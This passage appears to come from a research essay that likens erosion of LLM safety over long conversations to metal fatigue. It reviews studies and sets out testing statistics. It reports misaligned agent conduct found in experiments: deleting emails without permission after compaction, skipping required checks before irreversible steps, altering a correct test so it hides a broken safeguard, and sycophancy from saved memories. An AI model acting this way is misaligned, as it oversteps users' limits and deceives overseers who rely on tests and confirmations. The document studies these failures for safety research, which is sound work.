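Inputs of random tokens are unusual in content as well as length. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) came closer to changing length alone in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They inserted filler between the information and the question in short problems covering arithmetic, school mathematics, general knowledge and programming. They also asked the models to copy out each problem word for word, to check that the models could still find it. With about 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems exactly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24 per cent.

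The researchers then replaced the essays with blank space, and accuracy still fell. In two open-weight models, they also masked the filler so that the model's attention skipped it. The model then processed the same words as in the short version, but with a larger gap between their position numbers. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list fell from 97 to 47 per cent. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell by 20 points, and Mistral's fell by 15.

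Du and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that training leaves models with a bias towards some positions. Long distances are scarce even in long documents. In a text of 32,000 tokens, 31,000 pairs of tokens are 1,000 tokens apart, but only 1,000 pairs are 31,000 apart. A model therefore gets much less practice in relating distant tokens. This scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by up to 20 points when the researchers put the blank space before the whole problem and kept the information next to the question.

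Larger commercial models were generally more robust. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no errors on the addition task at any length, and Gemini scored 6 to 9 points higher on school mathematics with blank space than without it. The figures for Claude are less reliable because the paper prints the same four numbers for two different tasks.

The tests measured problem-solving rather than safety, on models that newer ones have since replaced. But they show that a long input can impair a model even without earlier turns, pressure or mistakes. The neutral filler in the Fatigue Index experiments had a similar effect, lowering attention to the prompt from the first token of output.

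A context can also be unusual without being long. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) studied systems in which a separate encoder converts text into a compact numerical form before the main model reads it. Compression lowered LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 99 to 77 per cent, while refusals of safe prompts stayed near zero. These failures occurred without a long conversation, although compression may also have blurred the details that made a request look harmful.

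### When filler is not enough

Experiments that pad the context with filler text may provide little evidence about erosion under pressure. A user who argues for fifty turns adds arguments, concessions and new requests as well as tokens, and several studies suggest that this content matters more than its length.

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave 12 models eight formatting rules during a simulated software investigation. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report that tested all eight rules. In one version, the model also received descriptions of 20 extra cloud-computing tools, which added about 10,000 tokens.

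For two models, Gamage replaced the descriptions of cloud tools with descriptions of 20 neutral monitoring tools. The neutral descriptions were longer, averaging 620 tokens each against 482, so they should have caused at least as many failures if length were responsible. Instead, the content of the cloud tools accounted for 62 to 100 per cent of the added failures. In the statistical analysis, the number of turns had a negligible effect, while the number of tokens was associated with failure. That association may partly reflect content, because the version with cloud tools added both tokens and cloud-related content. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules in 363 trials, so the problem does not affect every model.

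*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that retrieve records of their past tasks. Retrieving these records made attacks on the agents more successful. When the researchers replaced the records with the same length of additional instructions, the attack success rate stayed close to its original level. The comparison is imperfect, though, because more detailed instructions might themselves make an agent more careful.

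Filler can matter more when a model's safety depends on an instruction in the context. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a protective system prompt (standing instructions at the start of the context) became less effective as filler was added. With enough filler, the model was less well protected with the prompt than without it. Changes applied to the model's internal activations at every token remained effective. This suggests that the distance between an instruction and the request it should govern is part of the problem.

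The task itself can also get harder as it gets longer. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine models chains of dependent operations in three forms: one operation per turn, one per turn with a shortened history, and all in a single prompt. Success declined at about the same rate in the single prompt as in the full conversation, and faster with the shortened history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. But shortening the history removed some of the models' earlier work, which they may have needed. The paper's projections should also be treated with caution, because they give a 42 per cent chance of completing eight steps at an average reliability of 0.61 per step, while 0.61⁸ is about 2 per cent.

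Some failures in very long runs don't seem to depend on length. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, describes a simulated vending-machine business in which every model had some runs that collapsed into repetitive loops. The collapses showed no clear relation to how full the context was.

### Safety training with long contexts

In *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a training set of 17,000 safe responses to prompts averaging 40,900 tokens. Some prompts combined a harmful question with harmless documents, and others contained harmful text. To test whether length mattered, the researchers also made a version with the same questions and responses but without the long contexts. They trained models on each version, mixed with general long-context data, and tested them on multiple-choice safety questions about long texts.

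| Training, besides general long-context data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with no further training | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| Ordinary short safety data (HH-RLHF) | 44.7 | 52.3 |
| Short version of the new data | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Long version of the new data | 54.5 | 63.7 |

The numbers are percentages of safe answers. Ordinary safety data and general training on long texts did little to increase safe answers, even in combination. Training a model on many long documents may therefore not make safe behaviour in them familiar. The long version of the safety data gave the best results, as the unusual-input account predicts.

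However, the short version alone produced most of the gain, 7.2 of 11.3 points for Llama and 7.6 of 12.2 for Qwen. The long version's remaining advantage may not be specific to long texts. In both models, it scored about 20 points higher than the short version on a separate test of short prompts with added attacks, but only 4 or 5 points higher on the long test, so the long examples may simply have been better safety training.

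The benefit extended beyond the 32,000-token training limit. In a separate run without the general long-context data, Qwen's score improved by 15 points on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, though Llama's by only 1.4. Huang and colleagues tested which answer a model selected, and the model might write something different in an open conversation.

Another benchmark with the same name, *LongSafety* (2025), did use open-ended tasks. Most of the 16 models it tested gave safe responses less than 55 per cent of the time. According to Hadeliya and colleagues, its inputs were around 5,000 tokens long, which is short for current models.

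### Measuring how unusual a context is

Calling a context unusual explains little about why a model failed unless someone can measure how unusual the context is before the failure. Otherwise, the failure itself is the only evidence that the context was unusual.

A developer with access to the training data could count the safety examples that have a given length, number of turns or pattern of earlier concessions. Outsiders could use a model's own probabilities. For a context of *n* tokens, the average surprise per token is

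−(1/*n*) log *p*(*c*)

Random tokens would score very high on a measure of how unlikely the model finds a text. A fluent hundred-turn conversation would probably score low, partly because the model wrote half of it by choosing tokens it considered likely. The conversation would be ordinary by this measure, even if nothing like it appears in the safety training examples. Anyone who claims that long conversations are unusual inputs therefore has to specify which training data they differ from.

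Long contexts are also less unusual than they were. Companies now sell models that accept a million tokens or more, and OpenAI has trained at least one model specifically for long runs. If unfamiliar length causes erosion, it should lessen as training on long conversations becomes more common. Any remaining failures should occur mostly in contexts that the safety examples still lack.

### Inference from the context

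Under both the wear and distribution-shift explanations, a late unsafe reply is a malfunction. A third explanation is that the model is predicting what sort of text comes next, as it was trained to do. Just as it predicts a list of ingredients after the opening of a recipe, it may predict that an assistant that has granted questionable requests for many turns will grant another. Calling this "inference" describes a pattern in the model's outputs and does not imply deliberate reasoning.

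*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* derives its S-shaped curve from this idea. Applied to an assistant that could be either cautious or permissive, Bayes' rule gives

odds of permissive after context *x* = starting odds × *p*(*x* | permissive) / *p*(*x* | cautious)

Suppose the odds that the assistant is permissive rather than cautious start at 1 to 1,000, and each permissive reply in the context is three times as likely to come from a permissive assistant as from a cautious one. After *n* such replies, the odds are 3ⁿ to 1,000. The probability is then about 7 per cent after four replies, 42 per cent after six and 87 per cent after eight. In real models, later examples have less effect than earlier ones, which slows the change. Neutral filler is equally likely from either assistant, so it leaves the odds unchanged, while a refusal lowers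 them.

The experiments behind this account gave a model up to 128 questions about whether it would make a certain statement, with answers already filled in to match a personality such as a narcissist's. The matching answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so the model could not match the personality by repeating one word. The researchers also added a fixed direction to the model's internal activations, which they modeled as a change in the starting odds. Their equation predicted the model's answers at intervention strengths not used to fit it, with an average correlation of 0.98. These experiments tested agreement with a personality's statements, which is quite different from helping a user build a weapon.

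*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) separated this effect from length by comparing a model's internal states after equal numbers of statements from three personalities and subtracting what the states had in common. The remainder moved almost all the way to the state associated with the correct personality, averaging 0.96 on a scale where 1 is a complete match. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) connected such behaviour to training. It found that a weighted average of two Bayesian predictors could describe how models responded to examples, and that the weights depended on the amount and variety of the models' training data.

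*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in the internal states of three models that separates their usual assistant character from other roles. The researchers generated 100 ordinary conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. If each turn wore the model down, conversations of similar length should have produced similar drift.

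The latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position along this axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. *The Assistant Axis* concludes that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where the model was before. This may be too strong, because a message also reveals the subject of the conversation, which stays the same from turn to turn. The prediction could therefore come largely from distinguishing therapy conversations from coding ones.

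In another test, the first turn gave the model a role and an unrelated question, and the second contained a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant character, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role also mattered, since demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both were about equally far from the assistant character. The effect appeared at the second turn, so it didn't require a long conversation or a long context.

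Inference could also explain why Gamage found that prohibitions failed while requirements held. Mistral Large 3's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73 to 33 per cent between turns 5 and 16, but every reply still contained the incident number. Each incident number gives the model an example to continue, whereas the absence of bullet points is a less obvious sign of a rule. Gamage instead attributes the difference to weaker attention to the rules, and the experiment did not test either mechanism directly.

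Users often want a model to draw conclusions from the context. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) compared conversations with and without a clarification from the user that their purpose was harmless. Helpfulness in the two groups diverged sharply at the second turn and then stabilised, while the clarifications caused only a small rise in harmfulness. A model that ignored its context would avoid some unsafe replies, but it would also ignore legitimate explanations. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) also examines the effect of text with no persuasive purpose, such as material a model reads while researching a topic.

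The inference account does not easily explain why safety declined over the long conversations in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, since most of them began with a safe reply, which is evidence of a cautious assistant. One possible answer is that a user who keeps asking after a refusal makes the conversation resemble others in which the assistant eventually gave in. But if both refusals and concessions can count as evidence of a permissive assistant, the account can explain any result.

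### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Before testing the model's reply, researchers could estimate how strongly a transcript suggests a cautious or a permissive assistant. They could calculate the transcript's probability after an instruction to be cautious and again after an instruction to be permissive, then take the ratio. They could also measure the transcript's average surprisal and see which of the two numbers better predicts unsafe replies.

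Researchers could also put the same harmful request at the end of different contexts. The predictions in the table assume that a context is unusual because of its length.

| Context before the request | Wear | Unusual input | Inference from context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long neutral filler | Little change | Change in either direction | Little change |
| Long conversation in which the assistant refuses similar requests | More unsafe replies | Change in either direction | Fewer unsafe replies |
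| Short conversation in which the assistant grants similar requests | Little change | Little change | More unsafe replies |
| Transcript of a failed conversation, given to a fresh copy | Returns to original behaviour | Fails as before | Fails as before |

The long conversation with repeated refusals would be especially informative if the researchers wrote the refusals in advance rather than selecting conversations that happened to stay safe. Temkit's one-sided verdicts are only a partial substitute because they did not involve refusals.

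More than one explanation may be correct. Length and earlier errors both lowered accuracy in smaller models on the running-total task, and a real conversation could combine an unfamiliar length with earlier concessions by the assistant. Training experiments could estimate the size of each effect. One group of models would train on long, harmless conversations, and another on short conversations in which the assistant grants a questionable request and then refuses the next one. The long conversations should help more if unfamiliar length is the main cause of erosion, and the short ones should help more if the model is continuing a pattern of concessions.

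## When memory and retraining carry effects past a reset

The argument from reset applies only to stateless models, but many products built on these models save text from one conversation and add it to the next. Some developers also train their models on conversations, which changes the weights. The table lists five ways earlier exchanges can still have effects after their original text has left the context, from least to most permanent.

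| Route | What the system stores | What a new conversation inherits | What erases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary in place of older messages | Nothing, unless someone continues from the summary | A reset |
| Saved user memory | Short statements about the user | The statements, as text in the context | Deleting the statements and anything derived from them |
| An agent's own notes | Files of preferences and procedures | Any files the agent loads | Deleting or correcting the files and their copies |
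| Training on past conversations | New weights in a later model | The new weights, for every user of that model | Returning to the old weights, or retraining without the conversations |
| Weight updates during use | New weights in the running model | The new weights, for everyone who uses that copy | Loading a saved copy of the old weights |

### Degrees of repair

Engineers classify repairs by the condition they leave a system in. A perfect repair leaves it as good as new. A minimal repair gets it working again but leaves it "as bad as old", a phrase that *A bathtub pattern for repairable systems* (Langston, Finkelstein and Cha, 2025) applies to replacing one small component of a larger machine. For example, a mechanic who changes a snapped belt in an old engine leaves the other parts as worn as they were. An imperfect repair falls between the two. ReliaWiki's *Imperfect Repairs* compares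 it to fitting a car with a used tyre. Langston and colleagues also consider worse-than-minimal repairs, which leave a system worse than before.

A full reset leaves a chat with a stateless model as good as new. Compaction and deletion often achieve less.

### Summaries that replace a conversation

Compaction replaces older messages with a summary when a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can read. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version in which, once the input passes a set number of tokens, the service has the model summarise the conversation and continues from the summary. This can help by leaving out old mistakes, but it can also leave out a rule that the user stated only once.

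Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete from an inbox, and told it not to act until they said so. They compacted the conversation into a summary at 100,000 tokens and then sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted emails without permission in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of them afterwards. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction to wait. The agent deleted emails without permission in two of those 25 sessions (8 per cent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 per cent).

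When the user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the missing rule was a large part of the problem but perhaps not all of it. In at least one session, the summary had also changed the task to deleting promotional emails and spam, so the model received the restated rule alongside a goal that called for deletion.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) reports a complete recovery in one model, GLM-5.1, which broke a rule in 60 per cent of runs when a summary omitted it and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary. Across seven models, a single compaction raised violations from zero to 30 per cent. Most of the increase came from rules specific to an organisation, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, for which violations rose by 50 percentage points. The rise was 6 points for prohibitions that models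 often follow without being told, such as a ban on disclosing personal data. We would expect this pattern if compaction removes text and leaves the weights unchanged, since only the organisation's rules depended entirely on the context.

In these tests compaction was a worse-than-minimal repair, because the agents followed the rules before compaction and often broke them afterwards. One model, DeepSeek-V4, broke the rules more often after compaction (16 of 27 runs) than when it had never received them (10 of 27), but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

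The loss can grow when a system compacts the same task repeatedly. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents rebuilt existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, 0.9 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.9 from the tenth and 2.7 from the thirtieth, even though the summarizer was told to include constraints that should persist. Each summary is based on the one before, so a rule that is left out of one can't reappear in later ones.

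Part of that rise may reflect a change in the mix of models. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex were missing an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. If Claude's runs involved fewer compactions, the later averages would come mostly from the other models. The experiment also does not show that missing rules led to cheating, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

The loss was smaller in real sessions. Salle and colleagues identified 269 user constraints in 44 coding sessions and found that 81 per cent survived the next compaction. The summaries lost 6 per cent of the requirements for what to build, but about 36 per cent of instructions on how to work and 37 per cent of instructions on what to leave alone. An agent can often recover the purpose of a program by rereading its own code, but an instruction not to touch a folder may exist only in the conversation.

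An operator can reverse the loss if the original messages still exist. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, compaction changes only what the model receives, and the agent keeps the full history, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. An engineer can't restore a cracked axle this way because there is no stored copy of the undamaged metal.

### Saved memories about a user

A memory feature turns part of a chat into a short statement, such as "the user is a vegetarian", and adds it to the context of later chats. If *m* is the saved text, opening a new chat restores *c*₁ but keeps *m*, so the model samples its reply from *p*(*y* | *m*, *c*₁, *θ*) instead of *p*(*y* | *c*₁, *θ*).

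Saved memories can increase sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" for cases in which a stored belief or personal detail sways an answer that should be neutral. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested three memory systems on conversations in which users expressed misconceptions about science, medicine and ethics. Sycophancy rates were up to 40 per cent higher with the memory systems than when the models had the conversation itself in context.

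Bensal and colleagues mainly blame how the systems choose what to save. They keep snippets of what the user wrote and drop the material that corrected it. A user might claim that antibiotics cure colds and be told clearly why they don't, yet the saved memory might record only the user's belief. The later error comes from a poor record of the conversation, and a better record would prevent some of it. Three changes to one memory system substantially reduced sycophancy without worsening the system's recall of facts.

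According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ*, a saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, so deleting the chat may not remove its effects. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete the memory, the chat and any other source that contains the fact, such as archived chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured what remains after an incomplete deletion. They gave an agent an invented secret code, let the system summarise its records, and then deleted the record that contained the code. When asked once for the code, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced it in about two-thirds of cases. Matched agents that had never received the code never produced it. This result was partly built into the test, because the summary copied the records word for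 word. But three models still reconstructed the code in 62 to 99 per cent of cases in a separate test, where only its parts survived in different records, along with a public rule for joining them.

It is unclear whether this deletion was a minimal or a partial repair, because the researchers did not measure how often the model gives the code without any deletion. If that rate is also about two-thirds, deleting the record achieved nothing. When they rebuilt every summary without the deleted record, recovery fell to zero in the settings they tested, so for that code the system was as good as new. They could do this because they had a complete list of which summaries used which records, which a commercial service may not have.

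### Notes that an agent writes for itself

Agents that work over many sessions often keep files of user preferences or procedures that worked. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when all the earlier sessions are harmless. An agent doing a small chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, stopped to ask for confirmation, and the user replied that there was no need to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote itself a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a simulated high-stakes task, such as a large payment.

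Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took an irreversible step without the necessary check in less than 1 per cent of runs when they had no note, and in 35 to 81 per cent when they had their own notes, depending on the model and the type of task. Claude Fable 5 did so in only about 5 per cent of runs with its own notes, so the effect is not inevitable. Because the tasks were designed to expose the problem, these rates do not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

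The notes could shift behaviour in opposite directions. After users asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to someone else's better one 55 per cent of the time, up from 21 per cent. After users complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60 per cent of sound arguments, up from about 1 per cent. Stored text can also improve a system. Anthropic reports that clearing old material from the context improved performance on an internal search test by 29 per cent, and that adding a memory tool raised the improvement to 39 per cent.

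In another experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests and then met a correct test that had exposed a broken safeguard. In 82 per cent of runs with notes from ten repair sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the correct test so that it no longer caught the fault. It did so in under 1 per cent of runs with the full transcripts of those sessions, and in 3 per cent with no memory. For this model, the harm came from its own condensed notes rather than the history itself. For Sonnet 4.6, the transcripts were harmful too, raising the rate from 11 to 45 per cent.

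An operator can open these files, correct them or copy them to another agent, which will then behave in much the same way if it uses the same model. But reading the files does not reliably show whether an agent will act safely. Liang and colleagues rated how broad a permission each note gave, and found that agents with the narrower notes still acted unsafely in 79 per cent of runs, compared with 86 per cent for those with the broadest.

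### Whether the effects of stored text add up

The best evidence for build-up comes from Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*. They filled the memories of simulated office assistants with routine work and gave them the same questions at different stages. In systems that searched widely through old records, the share of answers made unsafe by memory rose to between 30 and 50 per cent. The questions were chosen because they had caused trouble in a pilot run. Shuffling the order of the work changed the size of the effect in some systems but did not remove the trend, which Miner's rule would also predict.

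However, these errors come from retrieving the wrong records, not from accumulated damage like a crack. A medical practice's assistant with notes on more patients has more opportunities to retrieve the wrong patient's details. In a system that favoured recent records, the error rate stayed roughly flat, often at 10 to 20 per cent, however much work had gone before. Changing how the software searches its memory can therefore reduce the risk without undoing past work.

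Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, has described a hypothetical scenario in which long-term memory causes an AI system to drift. In an invented example of such drift, an agent records that its user dislikes interruptions. In the next session it reads this note, skips a routine check, and records that doing so saved time. Some sessions later it combines the two notes into a rule against routine checks. The weights never change, but each new note depends on earlier ones, much as a crack's growth depends on its current length.

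Liang and colleagues found evidence for one step of this process, since 93 per cent of 599 permission notes were broader than the instruction behind them. Their evidence on repetition is mixed. In the software-test experiment, each agent updated its own note over up to 15 sessions. Sonnet 4.6 hid the fault in 52 per cent of runs after one session and 99 per cent after 15. Sonnet 5 levelled off at about 80 per cent after five. Opus 4.8 rose from 8 per cent after five sessions to 41 after ten, then fell to 18 after 15. Each figure is based on only six notes, so one unusual note could change it a lot. Still, a fall after further exposure is much easier to explain if an agent improved its note than if each session used up part of a fixed life.

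### Training on past conversations

A developer can also use old conversations to train a later model. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* exempts temporary chats and the content of Team and Enterprise customers from training, which implies that other chats may be used, subject to the user's choices. Training on these chats leaves small adjustments spread across the new model's weights. Everyone who uses that model gets the same adjustments, including people who never had a long conversation. Deleting a chat after training does not reverse them.

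In its simplest form, a training step changes the weights from *θ* to

*θ*′ = *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*)

Here *L* measures how poorly the model predicts a reply chosen by the developer, ∇*L* is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and *η* is the size of the step. Suppose a conversation ends with dangerous advice at turn 100. Training on that advice makes it more likely in future, while training on a refusal in its place makes it less likely. The same conversation can therefore weaken or strengthen a later model, whereas a load cycle that damages an axle cannot also be used to strengthen it.

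The surest way to erase a conversation's effect on a model is to restore the weights from before it was trained on that conversation, or to train again without it. Researchers are also developing machine unlearning methods to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model without starting over, though some of that influence may remain.

### Weights that change during use

Some experimental systems update their weights during use, a technique often called test-time training. If such a system keeps the new weights, it is no longer stateless, and opening a new chat is only a minimal repair, because it removes the failed conversation but leaves the weights altered. An inspector could detect the change from a checksum without a transcript, and a copy with the original weights might not reproduce the behaviour even with the full context. In these respects the system resembles a fatigued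 part more closely than any system that stores only text does.

The effects of separate conversations would not simply add up, however. Suppose the first conversation changes the weights from *θ*₀ to *θ*₀ + *u*₁, and the second adds *u*₂, which the system calculates from the already altered weights. Subtracting *u*₁ later leaves *θ*₀ + *u*₂, which generally differs from the weights the model would have had without the first conversation. For the same reason, the order of the conversations can matter, though only slightly when the changes to the weights are very small.

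If the operator saved *θ*₀, loading that file restores the original model exactly, however many conversations have followed. Without a saved copy or a complete record of the updates, it may be impossible to recover the original. Restoring a model on Friday from Monday's file also erases anything useful it learned during the week.

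## How each framing would have a long conversation tested

If a stateless model wore out, a tester would have to run each conversation from its first turn and wait for a failure. If a long conversation is an unusual input, the tester can take an existing one, stop at the user's hundredth message and sample the model's reply. Both methods work on a stateless model, but they take different amounts of work and measure different things, and some calculations that engineers use with the first method give wrong answers for text.

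### A programme based on fatigue

An endurance test runs a whole conversation or agent task turn by turn to see when the model fails. To follow the procedure for metal, a tester would first sort user messages into levels of pressure, from a polite request to a threat. A simulated user would then send messages of one level until the model gave an unsafe reply. After many runs at each level, the tester could plot pressure against turns to failure, as on an S–N curve.

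Real users vary how much pressure they put on a model during a conversation. Engineers have the same problem with irregular loads on a wing or a bridge. They use rainflow counting to pair the peaks and troughs of a load history into complete cycles, then count the cycles of each size and add up the damage with Miner's rule. Text has no obvious peaks and troughs to pair, and the pressure of a message may depend on what came before it. For example, a friendly message may push a model harder just after a threat than on its own.

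The last step is to divide the measured life by a safety factor and set a limit. Suppose half of all conversations fail by turn 60, and a developer divides by three and ends every conversation at turn 20. If failures cluster around turn 60, as they might in a part that wears out, very few conversations will fail before the limit. If a conversation that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail at every turn, about 21 per cent will fail by turn 20. The developer would do better to read the failure rate at turn 20 from the test results.

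The number of turns is also a poor measure of what is in the model's context. A user who reaches a turn limit can paste the whole transcript into the first message of a new chat, and the model then receives almost the same text at turn 1. Twenty turns with long documents attached can contain more tokens than a hundred short exchanges. A token limit would cover both cases, but it would miss a short conversation in which the model has already made several concessions.

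### Miner's rule across a reset

If a model lasts 100 mild turns or 10 strong ones, Miner's rule predicts failure after 50 mild and 5 strong, because 50/100 + 5/10 = 1. The rule has no term for a reset, because taking the load off a metal part does not mend it. If a user sends the 50 mild messages on Monday and the 5 strong ones in a new chat on Tuesday, the sum is still 1. But the model receives none of Monday's text on Tuesday, so Monday's conversation does not change its chance of getting through the 5 strong turns.

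The rule works even less well when many people use the same weights. Twenty strangers who each sent five mild messages would together use up the model's entire fatigue life.

A careless test could nevertheless seem to confirm the rule. Suppose the two figures are medians and the hazard per turn is constant, at about 0.7 per cent for a mild turn and 6.7 per cent for a strong one. About 71 per cent of users then get through 50 mild turns without a failure, and the same share get through 5 strong ones. Half get through both, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The other half see a failure by the time Miner's sum reaches 1, whether or not they open a new chat in between. A tester might conclude that the turns had caused cumulative damage, even though earlier turns had not raised the risk of failure on later ones.

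A better comparison uses only the users who had no failure in the 50 mild turns. If the hazard is constant, 29 per cent of them see a failure during the five strong turns, the same as users who start with the strong turns. If the mild turns had used up half the model's life, the figure would be much higher.

### Where the fatigue framing helps

The fatigue analogy does encourage testers to run long tests. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* reports that existing multi-turn benchmarks usually stop after three to ten turns, and that the models it tested kept getting less safe well beyond that. OpenAI described a similar problem with agents in its July 2026 post on long-running models. During limited internal use, a model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI concluded that tests should match the length of real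 runs.

Engineers also test many samples of the same steel, because they expect the samples to fail after different numbers of load cycles. Conversations vary too. If half of all conversations failed by turn 100, a tester who ran three to that point would still have a one in eight chance of seeing no failures.

Test results should include samples that never break. Suppose a tester runs ten conversations to turn 100, and four fail, at turn 30 on average. Leaving out the other six would suggest that the model typically lasts 30 turns, although most of the conversations reached turn 100 without failing. The tester should record those six as lasting at least 100 turns.

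Testing to failure is a good habit, but a conversation can continue after the first unsafe reply, whereas a broken bar can't be tested further. Salmani and Lewis continued their conversations past that point and recommend measuring both the time to the first unsafe reply and the model's recovery after partial compliance. A model that corrects an unsafe reply at the next turn is less dangerous than one that keeps giving unsafe replies for another fifty turns.

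### A programme based on unusual inputs

Under the alternative framing, the tester first decides which contexts matter. To estimate the overall rate of unsafe replies in use, the tester draws contexts at random from real traffic. If only 1 per cent of contexts have more than 50 turns, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 100 of them. The tester can instead sample 1,000 of these long contexts and give each a tenth of the weight, which keeps the overall estimate correct and makes the estimate for long contexts more precise.

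To find out why long contexts cause failures, the tester replays transcripts that vary in length and content separately, and records the model's replies. For example, the rate of unsafe replies might be 1 per cent in a short neutral context, 3 per cent in a long neutral one, 10 per cent in a short one with pressure and 25 per cent in a long one with pressure. Length alone adds 2 points and pressure alone adds 9. If the two effects were additive, the last figure would be 12 per cent, so the other 13 points come from the combination. An ordinary endurance test could not separate these effects, because length and pressure increase together.

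### What the two programmes cost

Suppose a model fails at turn 100 in 10 per cent of conversations, and a tester wants to estimate this rate with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of one percentage point. For a rate *p* and *n* independent samples,

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Setting √(0.09/*n*) equal to 0.01 gives *n* = 900. In an endurance test, the model has to write 100 replies in each of 900 conversations, or 90,000 in total. If the tester already has 900 transcripts that end with the user's hundredth message, the model has to write only 900 replies in a replay test.

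The saving is smaller than a hundredfold because each replay must still read the whole context. At 300 tokens per exchange, that is about 30,000 tokens for each transcript and 27 million in total. An endurance test that caches earlier turns also processes each token only once, so replay has no advantage in reading. Replay does reduce the amount of text the model has to generate, which is slower and costs more per token than reading. Replays can also run in parallel, while the replies in a conversation have to be generated in order.

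The 90,000 replies also give more information, because they include 900 samples at every turn from 1 to 100. Replay would need as many replies to draw the same curve, but 9,000 replies, sampled at ten depths, would often be enough.

If no transcripts exist, a model must first write 99 replies in each of 900 conversations, or 89,100 in all. Replay then saves replies by reusing those transcripts across models. Testing five models by replay would take 93,600 replies, including those in the transcripts, compared with 450,000 for five endurance tests.

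Transcripts from one model may not represent conversations with another. An older model might give in at turn 30, and the user might spend the next 70 turns asking for details. Conversations with a newer model that would have refused at turn 30 would rarely continue that way.

In principle, a tester could correct for this by weighting each transcript by the probability that the new model would write its replies, divided by the probability that the old model would. But these ratios multiply across turns, so the weights soon become extreme. Suppose the ratio at each turn is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5. The average squared ratio is then 1.25, and the useful sample size shrinks by about that factor every turn. A set of 900 transcripts would have a useful sample size of about 97 after 10 turns and less than one after 99.

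Nor are several continuations of one transcript independent. Some transcripts lead to failure almost every time and others almost never, so ten replies to one transcript reveal less than one reply to each of ten. If *m* is the number of continuations per transcript and *ρ* is the correlation between two continuations of the same one, the sample is worth

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent replies. With 90 transcripts, 10 continuations of each and a *ρ* of 0.5, the 900 replies are worth about 164, and the standard error is 2.3 points instead of 1.

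The branching trees in the safety study have the same limitation. Half of the paths in each tree begin with the same first reply. Repeating the trees with ten random seeds helped, because each seed gave a new pair of first replies.

Sampling several continuations from each transcript is still worthwhile when transcripts take many replies to produce. If a transcript takes 99 replies and a continuation takes one, the most efficient number of continuations per transcript is √(99(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*), which is about 10 when *ρ* is 0.5. A tester could then match the precision of 900 full conversations with 495 transcripts and 4,950 continuations. This takes 53,955 replies, 40 per cent fewer than the endurance test, even though the tested model wrote every transcript. If *ρ* is 0.9, the best design saves only about 5 per cent of the replies.

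Endurance tests are feasible for small models. The long conversations in the safety study required about 765,000 replies from the tested models and nearly as many messages from the simulated users.

### Five tests that separate the framings

The table gives the result that each framing predicts for five experiments on a conversation in which a model has started to fail.

| Test | Fatigue | Unusual input |
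|---|---|---|
| Reset the context and repeat the first request | The model still fails more often than it did at turn 1 | The model behaves as it did at turn 1 |
| Replay the transcript in a fresh instance | The fresh instance behaves like a new model | The fresh instance fails as often as the old one |
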